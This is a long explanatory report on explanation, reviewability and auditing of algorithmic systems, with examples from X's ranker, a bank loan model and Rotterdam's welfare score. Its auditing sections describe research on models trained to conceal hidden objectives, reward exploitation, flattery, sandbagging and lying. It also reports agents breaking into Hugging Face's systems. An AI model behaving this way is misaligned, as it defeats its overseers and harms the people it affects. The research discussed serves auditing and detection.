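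The move to a learned model therefore made the code less informative, but the August release made X's system as a whole more open than it had been in January. A person who can run the ranker and has a user's history to feed in can change an author's verification status and see whether the score changes, so they no longer need a line of code such as "multiply by 4" to detect the effect.

Such an experiment shows how the live feed works only if X runs the same code, which outsiders cannot confirm from a repository. Musk promised in July 2026 to let third parties check, according to the Taiwanese report *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (TechNews, 2026). Even one missing value can matter. In late 2026, Peter Mick, a user who reads each release with a language model's help, found code that stops posts that fish for replies from earning points for predicted replies. The setting of the last switch needed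 to activate this code was not public, so Mick could only guess in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that it was on.

Some questions about a feed cannot be answered by reading its code. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues studied nearly 5,000 X users and found that turning on the "For You" feed may shift people's political opinions in a conservative direction, an effect that persisted after users returned to a chronological feed (summarised in Nature Asia, 2026). The code alone could not have shown this, because the result depends on what people post and how readers respond.

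### Explanations that expire

When Musk released the code in 2023, he said that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. Bekavac and Mayer found only two substantive updates to that repository, in July 2023 and September 2025. An accurate explanation of the published code could therefore have been wrong about the algorithm X was running for most of the time in between. PPC Land reported that in January 2026 Musk promised to publish the new code every four weeks, with notes on what had changed.

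Changes to the weights alone can reverse a result. X cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0 in the values it published in August 2026, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). By Mick's account, it then changed the weight for "not interested" four times by December, from −43.2 to −55.72. Take a post that a user has a 40% chance of liking and a 0.6% chance of marking "not interested", and suppose that a like is worth 0.708 throughout (Mick's figure for December) and that nothing else counts:

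August: 0.40 × 0.708 − 0.006 × 43.2 ≈ +0.02

December: 0.40 × 0.708 − 0.006 × 55.72 ≈ −0.05

The post, the user and the model's predictions are the same, but a score that was slightly positive is now negative.

A changed weight is at least a visible number, but when a developer retrains a network, all of its parameters can change at once, with no reason given for any of the changes. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that systems which keep learning from new data are difficult to make transparent just by releasing the model, because the release soon goes out of date. A bank that retrains its model every month needs to keep the old versions. Otherwise, the model used for a refusal in March may no longer exist when the applicant asks about it.

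### Chance and other people

The bank's card produces only three scores, so many people tie. Suppose the bank has money for 50 more loans and 80 applicants with 70 points. If the program draws lots, each applicant has a 62.5% chance. Nothing in the applicants' records distinguishes those who lose the draw from those who win, so any explanation that names a feature will be false. The bank can make the draw checkable by saving the random seed, the number the program starts from when it generates its random choices. Anyone with the seed and the list of applicants can repeat the draw exactly.

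The 2025 version of X's code includes an option to multiply the ranking weights by random factors that vary by user and day. This option is off in the published code. If X turned it on, a user's feed could change overnight even if nothing about the user or the posts had changed, and an outside researcher comparing two feeds could mistake the random differences for favouritism.

A language model that labels posts may give the same post a different label each time it runs, even with the same prompt and parameters. X saves each of Grok's labels and reuses it, so the label behind a particular decision is fixed. But an auditor who runs Grok again on the post may get a different label, so they need the saved one to know what the system acted on.

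Other people's data can matter as much as chance. If only 45 people have 70 points next month, they will all get loans. An applicant refused this month could get a loan then with the same record, so the full explanation of her refusal includes the data of the other 79 people. The bank can't give her their files, but it can tell her how many people applied and how many loans were available.

Designers can limit this dependence. In X's 2026 system, the model scores each post without using the other candidates as input, so the score does not depend on which posts are in the same batch. However, a later step lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, and the feed shows only the highest-ranked posts. A post can therefore get the same score from the model on two days but appear in a different place in the feed.

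### Evidence spread across several firms

A loan refusal may involve four firms, each of which holds a different part of the explanation:

| Firm | What it contributes | What it alone may know |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau | The record of late payments | Which lender reported the late payment, and when |
| Statement-reading firm | The estimate of debts | Why it counted transfers to a sister as repayments |
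| Model developer | The program that returns 0.794 | What data trained the model, and how it performed in tests |
| Bank | The cut-off and the refusal | Why it chose that cut-off, and what the loan officer did |

An explanation can be unavailable even when nobody is hiding anything, because each firm knows only part of what happened. The applicant deals only with the bank, so the bank has to explain the refusal. It may know that her debts were calculated as 13,000 but not why. The statement-reading firm could find the error quickly, but it has no contract with her and may not know that the bank refused her a loan. The developer doesn't know what cut-off the bank uses.

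Secrecy adds to a system's opacity. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how a system had calculated rental subsidies, because a third party had supplied it and intellectual property law protected it. They recommend that organisations make sure they can audit their suppliers or compel them to provide information. This is best done before signing the contract, when the supplier still wants the sale.

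The people who use a model can also make decisions harder to explain. A loan officer may retype a figure wrongly, overrule the program, or approve its recommendation without reading the file. If the officer approves one high-risk applicant in five after a conversation, examining the model cannot show why a particular applicant was refused. The bank's written procedure may not help either, because staff often depart from procedures. Cobbe and colleagues therefore insist on recording what happened rather than what should have happened. For example, timestamps could show that officers spend 20 seconds on each refusal when the procedure calls for a careful review, which no analysis of the model could reveal.

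They also add a fourth cause of opacity to Burrell's three, called unwitting opacity. It arises when the people responsible don't think to record something because they don't realise it will matter. A duty to disclose doesn't help here, since there is no record to disclose.

### Records that make a decision reviewable

Cobbe and colleagues propose designing systems so that someone can review them later, which they call reviewability. They base the idea on English administrative law, which imposes no general duty to give reasons. A court reviewing a public body's decision usually examines how the decision was made, not whether the outcome was right. It checks whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, had accurate facts, and made the decision rather than handing it to someone else. A reviewer can check many of these things about an automated decision without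 understanding the model. Cobbe and colleagues want to adopt administrative law's focus on the whole process, but not to impose public law standards on private companies.

They divide the process into four stages. For the loan system, the records might be these:

| Stage | What to record | A question the record could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The purpose of the system, the assessment of its risks, contracts with suppliers | Can the bank make the statement-reading firm explain an error? |
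| Model building | The source of the training data, the choice of features, rejected alternatives, test results | Did anyone test for differences by birthplace, and by what measure of fairness? |
| Decision-making | Inputs, outputs, versions and times; what the officer saw and did; what followed | Which debt figure did the program use, and where did it come from? |
| Investigation | Audits, findings and repairs; who received what information | Did the bank know about the error before this refusal? |

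Developers should record which measure of fairness they used, because different measures can conflict. When critics objected that COMPAS's error rates differed by race, its developers replied that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Both sides were broadly right, and in practice no score could have satisfied both measures. An auditor who finds only the words "tested for fairness" can't tell which measure the developers chose.

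Cobbe and colleagues advise against recording everything, even though it would be simpler, and recommend records that are relevant to the likely reviewer, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. Too much detail can overwhelm reviewers, and a company can even overwhelm them on purpose. Records can also put the people in them at risk. X's 2025 code can label posts as left, right or neutral and log how many of each kind it shows to each identified user. The logging is off in the published code and, according to a comment, the labels do not affect recommendations. Such a log could help an auditor look for political bias, but it would also reveal the political slant of the posts each user is shown.

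A log can show that the network received 13,000 and returned 0.794, but not why that input produced that output. A log that covers only part of the process can also lead people to blame the wrong component. If the bank carefully logs its model but not the statement-reading software, the model will appear to be the source of every complaint. Since the bank keeps its own log, an outsider also needs some assurance that nobody has altered it.

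### Tracing what an agent did

These problems increase when the bank uses an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task through many actions. An agent handling a loan application might read the file, search a company register, write to the employer, run the credit check and draft a recommendation. Suppose this takes 40 steps, each correct 99% of the time, and errors are independent. The chance that every step is correct is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so the agent makes at least one mistake on about a third of applications. If it opened the record of another person with the same name at step 12, the final recommendation may follow logically from the wrong person's record.

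The records that Cobbe and colleagues recommend for a single decision would have to cover every action: the tool the agent used, exactly what it sent and received, the versions of the model and the tool, and any approval by a person. Each entry should also identify the earlier results it relied on. The log has to include a copy of what the agent read, because a web page may have changed by the time anyone checks. A reviewer can then work back from the recommendation to step 12, much as Bekavac and Mayer worked back from the feed. This applies decision provenance, the tracing of data through a chain of systems and across organisations.

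A complete log of an agent's actions repeats the information the agent received from other systems, whether or not that information is accurate. Bekavac and Mayer describe files from Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, that a third party posted online in September 2026. When Muse tried to open a blocked address, it received the reason "safety blocklist", but the list included the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press. A log would have accurately recorded the reason Muse received, but a reviewer would have to ask the people who made the list why those sites were on it.

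The log also can't establish why the agent chose one action over another. It may include the agent's written reasoning, but that can leave out a decisive cause, as the tests with planted hints showed. The bank can get better evidence by saving the agent's state before each important step. It can then go back to step 12, supply the right person's record and let the agent continue. It can repeat this several times, since the agent may not take the same steps each time.

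## What affected people and everyday users can make of an explanation

Detailed records help people who have the time and skill to read them, but a refused applicant usually gets only a letter. Suppose the only reason given in the letter is that her debts exceed 40% of her income, a conclusion the bank reached using the mistaken figure of 13,000. If she thinks the refusal was wrong, she needs to see that figure and know where it came from. If she accepts it and wants to apply again, she needs to know how much debt to pay off and whether that would be enough. The loan officer needs to be able to tell when the program's output is wrong.

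| Need | What the person assumes | Information that serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Contesting a decision | It may be wrong | The data used and its source, a way to test the result, someone with authority to reverse it |
| Changing one's situation | It is right under the current rules | Realistic changes that would together be enough |
| Deciding when to rely on a system | Some of its outputs are wrong | How often it is right in similar cases, warnings about unusual ones, material for checking the output |

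Huang and Grote point out that these needs also require work from different people. Ordinary people can't test whether a model is reliable overall, so its developers and users have to show that it is, and the public needs only assurance that competent experts have checked. But an applicant who contests her own refusal has to find the error herself.

### Grounds for contesting a decision

An explanation can tell people why a decision was made without letting them check whether it was right. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, imagines a loan applicant who learns that her credit history was too short and her debts too high. She understands the refusal, but she can't check the figures, test how changes would affect the result or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Some people are told even less. *Transparency and safeguards*, from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator,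 describes an employer that told job candidates only, in its privacy policy, that screening "may be automated".

Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Challengers won or obtained a substantial settlement in 101 of the 109 resolved cases where they had some evidence about how the system behaved (93%), but in only 1 of the 11 where they had none. Stewart does not claim that the evidence caused the success. People with strong cases are more likely to sue, and 17 of the 28 cases without evidence were still in progress. One researcher also coded all the cases, and in borderline ones counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. Some challengers may therefore have been counted as having access because their case was strong. The figures are weak evidence of how much access would help a typical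 applicant.

She also needs to know what counts as a mistake. Suppose 30% of people with her record default, and the bank lends only where the risk is 15% or less. Freiesleben and colleagues would call the bank's refusal correct given her data, even if she would have repaid. Only evidence from outside the model, like the job contract mentioned earlier, could support her claim that she would repay.

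### Advice that works

A true reason may not be enough for people who want to change a decision. Under American public housing rules, a family can be ineligible because its assets exceed $100,000 or because it owns a home suitable to live in. When both applied to one family, a language model's explanation of the refusal cited only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) uses this example to introduce "recourse validity", which an explanation has if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision on the same request.

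With the bank's scorecard, the problem arises if the bank raises the cut-off from 60 points to 80. Either a late payment or high debt is then enough for a refusal, since each alone leaves an applicant with 70 points. If our applicant has both and her letter mentions only the debt, paying it off would take her from 40 points to 70, and the bank would refuse her again. At the old cut-off, paying off the debt would have been enough. In general, advice can work only if it covers at least one fact from every reason for the refusal, where a reason is a set of facts that together guarantee the refusal and are all needed to do so. Her late payment and debt form a single reason at the old cut-off but two separate reasons at the new one.

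Arunkumar V scored 141,750 explanations that 20 language models wrote for refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance and student aid. In six of the seven, when a refusal had several reasons, fixing just one almost never reversed it. Among explanations of such refusals that fully stated at least one true reason, 37% would have left a person who acted on them refused again. The strongest commercial models did much better, and 92% to 99% of their explanations gave a way to reverse the refusal. The standard prompt asked for only two to four sentences for an audit log, which may have encouraged models to stop at one reason. Asking for every rule behind the refusal helped all the open models that had room to improve.

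Tests of whether the stated reasons were true did no better than chance at finding the explanations that would fail, so a bank that checks its letters only for accuracy would miss the problem. It could instead use the scorecard to find the smallest sufficient change, which would also keep the letter short.

### When more detail hides a mistake

*Overreliance* usually means accepting a system's incorrect output, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online to test whether people do this less when they can see how a model works.

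Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments, most with help from a model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its formula or did not. Those with a model all saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so only the presentation differed.

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had an eight-feature model and no formula, although following it would have made them more accurate. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms much too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not, even though the formula showed the cause of the mistake.

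The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they told some of the 800 participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved estimates, and among those who received it, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. In the first two experiments, the people who saw the eight-feature formula, and so had the most information, did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating ordinary prices.

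Participants received a flat fee regardless of accuracy, so a loan officer who is accountable for bad loans might read more carefully than they did. Still, the suggested remedies would cost a bank little. It could flag unusual files, ask officers for their own judgment before showing them the program's output, and show the formula only on request.

### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can also change how much people trust a system without helping them judge it. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied 103 people on an online course who had graded one another's essays. A program adjusted the grades to correct for harsh or unreliable graders. Some students saw only their final grade, some also read a short explanation of the adjustment, and others saw that explanation, the original grades and how the program had changed them.

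Among students who got a lower grade than they expected, average trust on a scale from 0 to 6 was 3.0 with the grade alone, 3.7 with the short account and 2.8 with the full figures. Among the other students, trust did not vary reliably with the explanation. Kizilcec concludes that designers should provide neither too little information nor too much. This is sensible advice for a designer who wants users' trust, but the experiment did not test whether the grades deserved it. The short account mentioned an "expectation maximization algorithm", which few students could have checked, and a faulty program could have come with the same text. The full figures would have been more useful for a complaint, though students who saw them also reported understanding the system less. The groups averaged only about 17 students, so the result needed repeating.

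Language models can write a persuasive explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions, each with an AI's answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran a smaller study, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, in which 25 people for each form of explanation judged an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. In both studies, half of the AI's answers were wrong. The table shows how often people accepted the answers.

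| Study | What people saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| | Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| | Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| | Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| | Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| | Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |
| | The model's written reasoning | 75% | 54% |
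| | Summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, which probably explains why participants accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw only the answer. Participants accepted both kinds of answer more often when an explanation was added, and they rated the justification for wrong answers as highly as for right ones, at 5.5 out of 7. Links to sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers, although participants clicked on them only about a quarter of the time. Participants also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself.

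Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning increases misplaced trust too, but their figures give this little support. People who saw the reasoning accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer, and they accepted more of the right ones. Presenting both sides looks promising, but the groups were so small that a difference of a few points may be chance. The ratings are more worrying. In 83% of responses, people said the argument for the answer helped them understand how the AI had reached it, but a different model had written that argument afterwards. They said the same of the first model's own reasoning in 57% of responses.

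Explanations by language models sometimes help people catch errors, and sometimes raise only their confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports both outcomes. On visual puzzles, 27 people improved from 37% to 50% correct when they saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. On logic questions from the American law school admission test, with 20 people in each group, explanations raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, although the AI was right only 60% of the time. People who saw the explanations corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only its answers.

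The difference probably arises because readers can check a verbal argument against the question in front of them more easily than they can check a description of a visual pattern. If so, a loan officer should get explanations that refer to particular entries in the file. The officer can look up "monthly transfers of 300 counted as loan repayments", but not "high-risk spending profile". Even on the logic questions, though, people with explanations missed more than half of the AI's errors.

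### Does anyone read what is published?

Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that holding an algorithm to account requires a critical audience, meaning people who are willing and able to examine it. Their best example is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions that anyone could inspect. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that people had become less inclined to dispute the results once the model was open, so openness had made it more credible even with little inspection.

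This evidence consists of the developers' impressions, not a count of challenges before and after publication. Trusting an open model can also be reasonable, since a critic might spot any serious fault, but only if somebody is checking the model. Kemper and Kolkman say people often aren't, because few have the expertise, checking a model takes far longer than running it, and the developer may have replaced it by the time anyone finishes. Even a developer of Pensim2, a British pensions model, did not know how colleagues had derived some of its parameters.

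Expert reviewers may also share the developers' assumptions. One of Pensim2's reviewers was the US Congressional Budget Office, which used the same type of model. It was well placed to find technical errors but unlikely to question whether that type of model was suitable.

### Unions and other go-betweens

The critical audience can instead be go-betweens such as journalists, unions and advocates, who can see patterns that no single affected person could. Stewart describes a case in which the American agency that enforces employment discrimination law showed that a company's hiring software was rejecting older applicants. The company settled for $365,000. The agency could compare the results of many applications, while an individual applicant would have seen only one rejection.

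Work is a good test of this approach, because many employees are subject to the same system and may already have a union. According to EU research cited in ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems*, software already helps manage 42% of EU workers, and the share may reach 55.5% within five years. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* (2026) recommends what companies should provide, and its recommendations serve individual workers and their representatives in different ways.

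An individual worker should get specific reasons for a decision and the contact details of a person who can review it. For example, a courier should learn how many deliveries the company expected on a given day and how many it recorded, not just that deliveries were slow. The company should also supply context that the worker can't see. If it suspends a driver for faking a location, it should say whether other drivers were having trouble with location data at the time.

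Representatives need information about the whole system. Privacy International wants a public register of every algorithm used to manage workers, with its purpose, main inputs, updates and the staff available to review decisions. If the register shows two reviewers, each working seven hours a day, and the union knows that they receive 300 appeals a day, it can work out that each appeal gets less than three minutes. Companies should also let people run repeated tests on a copy of the system, though they could limit access to unions and recognised researchers. Privacy International suggests that collective agreements could still give workers access to confidential details.

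Privacy International does not report a trial of these proposals. But they would address Kemper and Kolkman's objection by giving information to organisations that have a reason to use it.

A go-between can't replace every individual explanation. A union with limited staff may reasonably spend its time on a pay rule that affects 5,000 drivers rather than on one driver's suspension. A journalist may want an unusual story, and an advocate may want a case that sets a precedent. Many loan applicants have no organisation to turn to. So the driver and the applicant still need reasons they can understand and a person who can correct a mistake.

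### What a simpler model would not solve

Many of the failures above involved simple systems. The apartment model just multiplied two numbers by fixed weights and added the results, yet people missed a price that was much too high. Language models gave advice that would not work even though the housing rules were public and exact. Affected people and everyday users are usually limited less by the model's complexity than by whether they understand the information, have time to check it and have the power to act on it.

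Power is the hardest of these to supply through better explanations. Stewart lists five points at which a challenge can fail. A person may get no reason, or a reason but no evidence. Someone with evidence may have nowhere to appeal, or may face a reviewer with no clear standards. A successful appeal may change nothing, as when a credit bureau admits an error but leaves it in the record. A simpler model makes it easier to give a reason and perhaps some evidence, but it does not create an appeal or make the bureau correct its files. Challenges can also fail because of the law. In all six cases against online platforms in Stewart's survey, the challengers had full access to evidence about the algorithm but lost because American law shields platforms from liability.

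Sometimes there is also nothing a person can reasonably change. Arunkumar V studied rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid, and found that between 45% and 86% of refusals with several reasons would stand whatever the applicant could reasonably change. These percentages are shares of possible combinations of facts, not of real applicants, so the true rates may be very different. Even a perfect explanation can't show people in this position how to qualify. They can only show that the data are wrong or campaign for different rules.

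Complexity matters more when someone has to judge a large language model's recommendation, because nobody can fully explain what caused it. A loan officer with enough time and the authority to overrule the model can still check an applicant's debt figure against the bank statements.

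## What auditors can find with different levels of access

An auditor is an expert from outside the team that built a system, and usually has the time and training that a refused applicant lacks. What the auditor can find depends largely on how much of the system its owner lets them see. Suppose a regulator suspects that the bank's program penalises people born abroad. The regulator could submit test applications, ask for the program itself, or ask how the developer built it, and would learn different things from each.

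### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and adds a fourth, "outside-the-box", for everything that surrounds the model.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it can answer about the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can submit inputs and see outputs | Does changing the birthplace on this application change the decision? |
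| Grey-box (partial) | Also sees some internal information, such as the probability of each output | Did a foreign birthplace bring an approved applicant closer to refusal? |
| White-box | Has the parameters and internal calculations, and can train the model further | Does suppressing the model's features for birthplace change its recommendation? |
| Outside-the-box | Has documents, code, training data, internal test results or help from staff | Did the developer know that the training data included few people born abroad? |

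Partial access can greatly reduce the testing an auditor needs to do. Suppose a language model recommends refusal with 95% probability if the applicant was born abroad and 75% if she was not. An auditor who sees only the recommendations needs dozens of runs with each birthplace to notice the difference, but one who sees the probabilities needs only one run with each.

White-box access speeds up the search for failures even more. To learn how small changes to 1,000 numerical inputs would affect an applicant's predicted risk, a black-box auditor must run the model 1,001 times, once with the original inputs and once for each change. A white-box auditor can calculate all 1,000 effects in one backward pass through the network. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box search methods as slow imitations of this calculation. White-box auditors can also train the model on a few new examples, which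 sometimes brings back a harmful ability that the developer tried to remove.

An auditor can have outside-the-box access without white-box access, or the reverse, so outside-the-box access is not a step above white-box access. It mainly helps auditors decide where to look. If the bank's files show that the developer tested for the effect of birthplace but not of postcode, the auditor can start with postcodes.

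*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because outputs are direct evidence of how a system behaves and querying works on any kind of model. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful but consider them insufficient for a rigorous audit. These positions are compatible, since a regulator needs queries to check a bank's account of its model and other information to know what to test. Companies resist deeper access partly to protect trade secrets, but they can let auditors run any analysis on the companies' own servers without letting them copy the parameters.

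### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose the regulator submits n test applications and finds no failures. If the model fails at a rate p and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ. The regulator can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make this chance less than 5%. The highest rate that remains possible is therefore given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

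Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes it as very accurate when the number of tests is large. After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. To show that it is below one in 100,000, the regulator needs about 300,000 clean tests. Those would cost $300 if each test is a short question at a tenth of a cent, or $1.5 million if each is a long task for an AI agent at $5.

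The bound holds only for inputs like those tested. Suppose the model refuses anyone whose letter mentions a particular village, and one letter in ten million does. A random sample of 300,000 letters has only a 3% chance of including one. The model's overall failure rate would still be tiny, but the bank would refuse everyone from that village. The tests also have to be independent, so 300,000 slight variations on ten letters would show little more than the ten letters do. A low failure rate also doesn't protect against people who have found an input that makes the model fail, since they can use it every time.

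A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box testing can prove a failure exists but that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that there are no failures.

### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers and not to admit doing so. Four teams then tried to discover this objective without being told what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) attributes the difference to access, since the auditors who had the model's parameters and training data uncovered the objective and the team that could only send queries did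 not.

The experiment is good evidence that wider access helps, but only one team had to work without it, and that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The experiment also doesn't show whether the parameters or the training data mattered more. Training data can be especially revealing when researchers plant a behaviour by training a model on documents that describe it, because an auditor may only have to find the documents. If a model had picked up a bad behaviour by accident, its training data would contain no such description.

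Sheshadri and colleagues followed this up with a much larger comparison. They made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent audited every version 16 times with each set of tools. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

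With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools raised this to between 52% and 58%, and none of them required access to the model's internals. In one tool, a second model supplied varied prompts, and the model being tested wrote the user's next message instead of its own reply. This exposed a version that gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. When writing as the user, it invented people who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent compared how it treated them with how it treated others. The agent found this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the versions that had it, and no white-box tool helped.

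White-box tools helped on some versions. For example, sparse autoencoders raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8. But on the versions with the strictest training against confessing, white-box tools did slightly worse on average than conversation alone. In the hardest group, no tool improved on conversation by more than about two percentage points.

These results may not conflict with those of 2025, because the two studies compared different things. The agent never received the training data, which may have been what helped the human teams most. It was also a small model from 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it often failed to use good evidence. When one tool showed features related to programming contests, the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed that the model it was auditing was faking solutions to programming problems. A better investigator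 would probably have learned more from the same tools. The successful black-box tools also required control over the prompt's format, which ordinary chatbot users don't usually have.

Black-box audits work best when a model's outputs reveal the behavior being audited. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models and found that an auditor without internal access succeeded more often on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias (a correlation of 0.79). Such audits may therefore become harder as models do more reasoning without writing it down. They are also weak against models that deliberately do badly on tests to hide an ability. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify these models in an earlier experiment, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), though it had only one team of auditors and ten models, too few to estimate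 how often detection would succeed.

### Matching access to the question

More access helps some audits more than others. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, on three auditing tasks. They varied how much of the audited model each probe could see, how many queries it got and the probe's size.

The first task was to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, as a regulator might do to compare predicted risk by birthplace. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, if the probe was large enough to use them. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference is calculated from the model's outputs, so having more of them improves the estimate.

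The second task was to detect a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. For example, a bank might run a regulator's foreign-born test applicant as someone born locally. Probes given only yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries they used. They did better with access to the model's internal activity, which is harder to match to a false input.

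The third was to tell whether a large language model's reply was a lie. Goyal and colleagues measured success as the chance that the probe rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 example conversations but no internal access, the probes averaged 0.90. With 100 examples and one internal layer, they averaged 0.92, and with 3,000 examples and the layer, they reached 0.98. But probes that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on averaged 0.67 on new kinds, and on some new kinds, more access made the probes worse. So an auditor with full access and an excellent test score could still miss a kind of lie that was missing from the examples.

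A regulator that wants to compare refusal rates should therefore ask for more test cases before the model's parameters. It has a much stronger reason to ask for the parameters if it doubts that the bank is answering honestly.

### The Rotterdam welfare score

Journalists have shown how much an audit can establish when the model is small. From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model to score welfare recipients for their risk of fraud, and each year it investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores. Some investigations involved home visits, and small errors could cost people their benefits. The model used 315 facts about each person and combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions. That makes up to 4,500 questions, which a computer can run almost instantly even though nobody could follow them all in their head.

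*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how the newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the system. The city released the source code, the list of variables, its own evaluations and eventually the model. It refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, but it had accidentally left the records, without names, in the code of a page of charts it sent the journalists.

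The journalists made two copies of everyone's record, identical except that one was marked male and the other female, and ran both through the model. The model was 1.25 times as likely to flag the female copies. Comparing the real men and women would have understated this effect. Women's scores were only 0.01 higher on average, but changing the gender alone moved the score by almost 0.02, so other differences between men and women had hidden about half of the effect. Comparing real parents with other people would have overstated the effect of having children. The model flagged parents much more often, but making everyone a parent of one child raised the number flagged by only 9%, so most of the gap came from other facts about parents' lives.

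These experiments required only the ability to run the model on realistic records, which is black-box access. The journalists needed the other material for several of their most damaging findings:

- Training data: only 52 of the people in it were under 27, when a representative set would have included about 880. Age was the most important variable and youth raised the score, so the model had learned how to treat young people from very few examples.
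- Variables: the inputs included caseworkers' subjective comments, some of them about people's appearance.
- Code: the city had written a program to check whether the model selected too many people of a particular gender, age or district, but it confirmed that it had not used it.
- Internal evaluations: the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than choosing people at random.

The list of scores would not have revealed any of this. The city had also found bias when it tested the model itself, and suspended it in 2021.

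The city withheld the records of who had committed fraud, so the journalists could not check whether the model flagged innocent women more often than innocent men. They also could not test every combination of 315 facts, so they tested profiles based partly on people they had interviewed. The model was more than five times as likely to flag people with the profile of a migrant mother as people with the opposite characteristics.

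### Why the same access settles less about a large model

In Rotterdam, the journalists could not answer the question about error rates because the city withheld a column of data. With that column, they could have answered it by counting, without understanding how the 500 trees worked together.

Even full disclosure of a large language model leaves many questions unanswered. An auditor of the Rotterdam model could change each of its 315 inputs in turn and measure the effect on everyone in the data. A language model that reads letters has no fixed list of inputs to change, because a letter can contain anything. The auditor first has to think of the right thing to test. The agent in Sheshadri and colleagues' study often failed at this step, even when it had relevant evidence.

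With full access to a language model, auditors can answer some questions, such as whether the training data include a particular document or whether suppressing a feature changes one answer. But no one can yet use that access to rule out all hidden behaviour in a large model. What an audit can find therefore depends on both access and technical opacity. A regulator should press hard for the model and all the data if the bank uses a small model, since these will answer most of the regulator's questions. If the bank uses a language model, the regulator should also ask for records of individual decisions and regular tests of the results, because the parameters alone will leave much unexplained.

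### Time, money and people

Even auditors with good access need time to use it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. They could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

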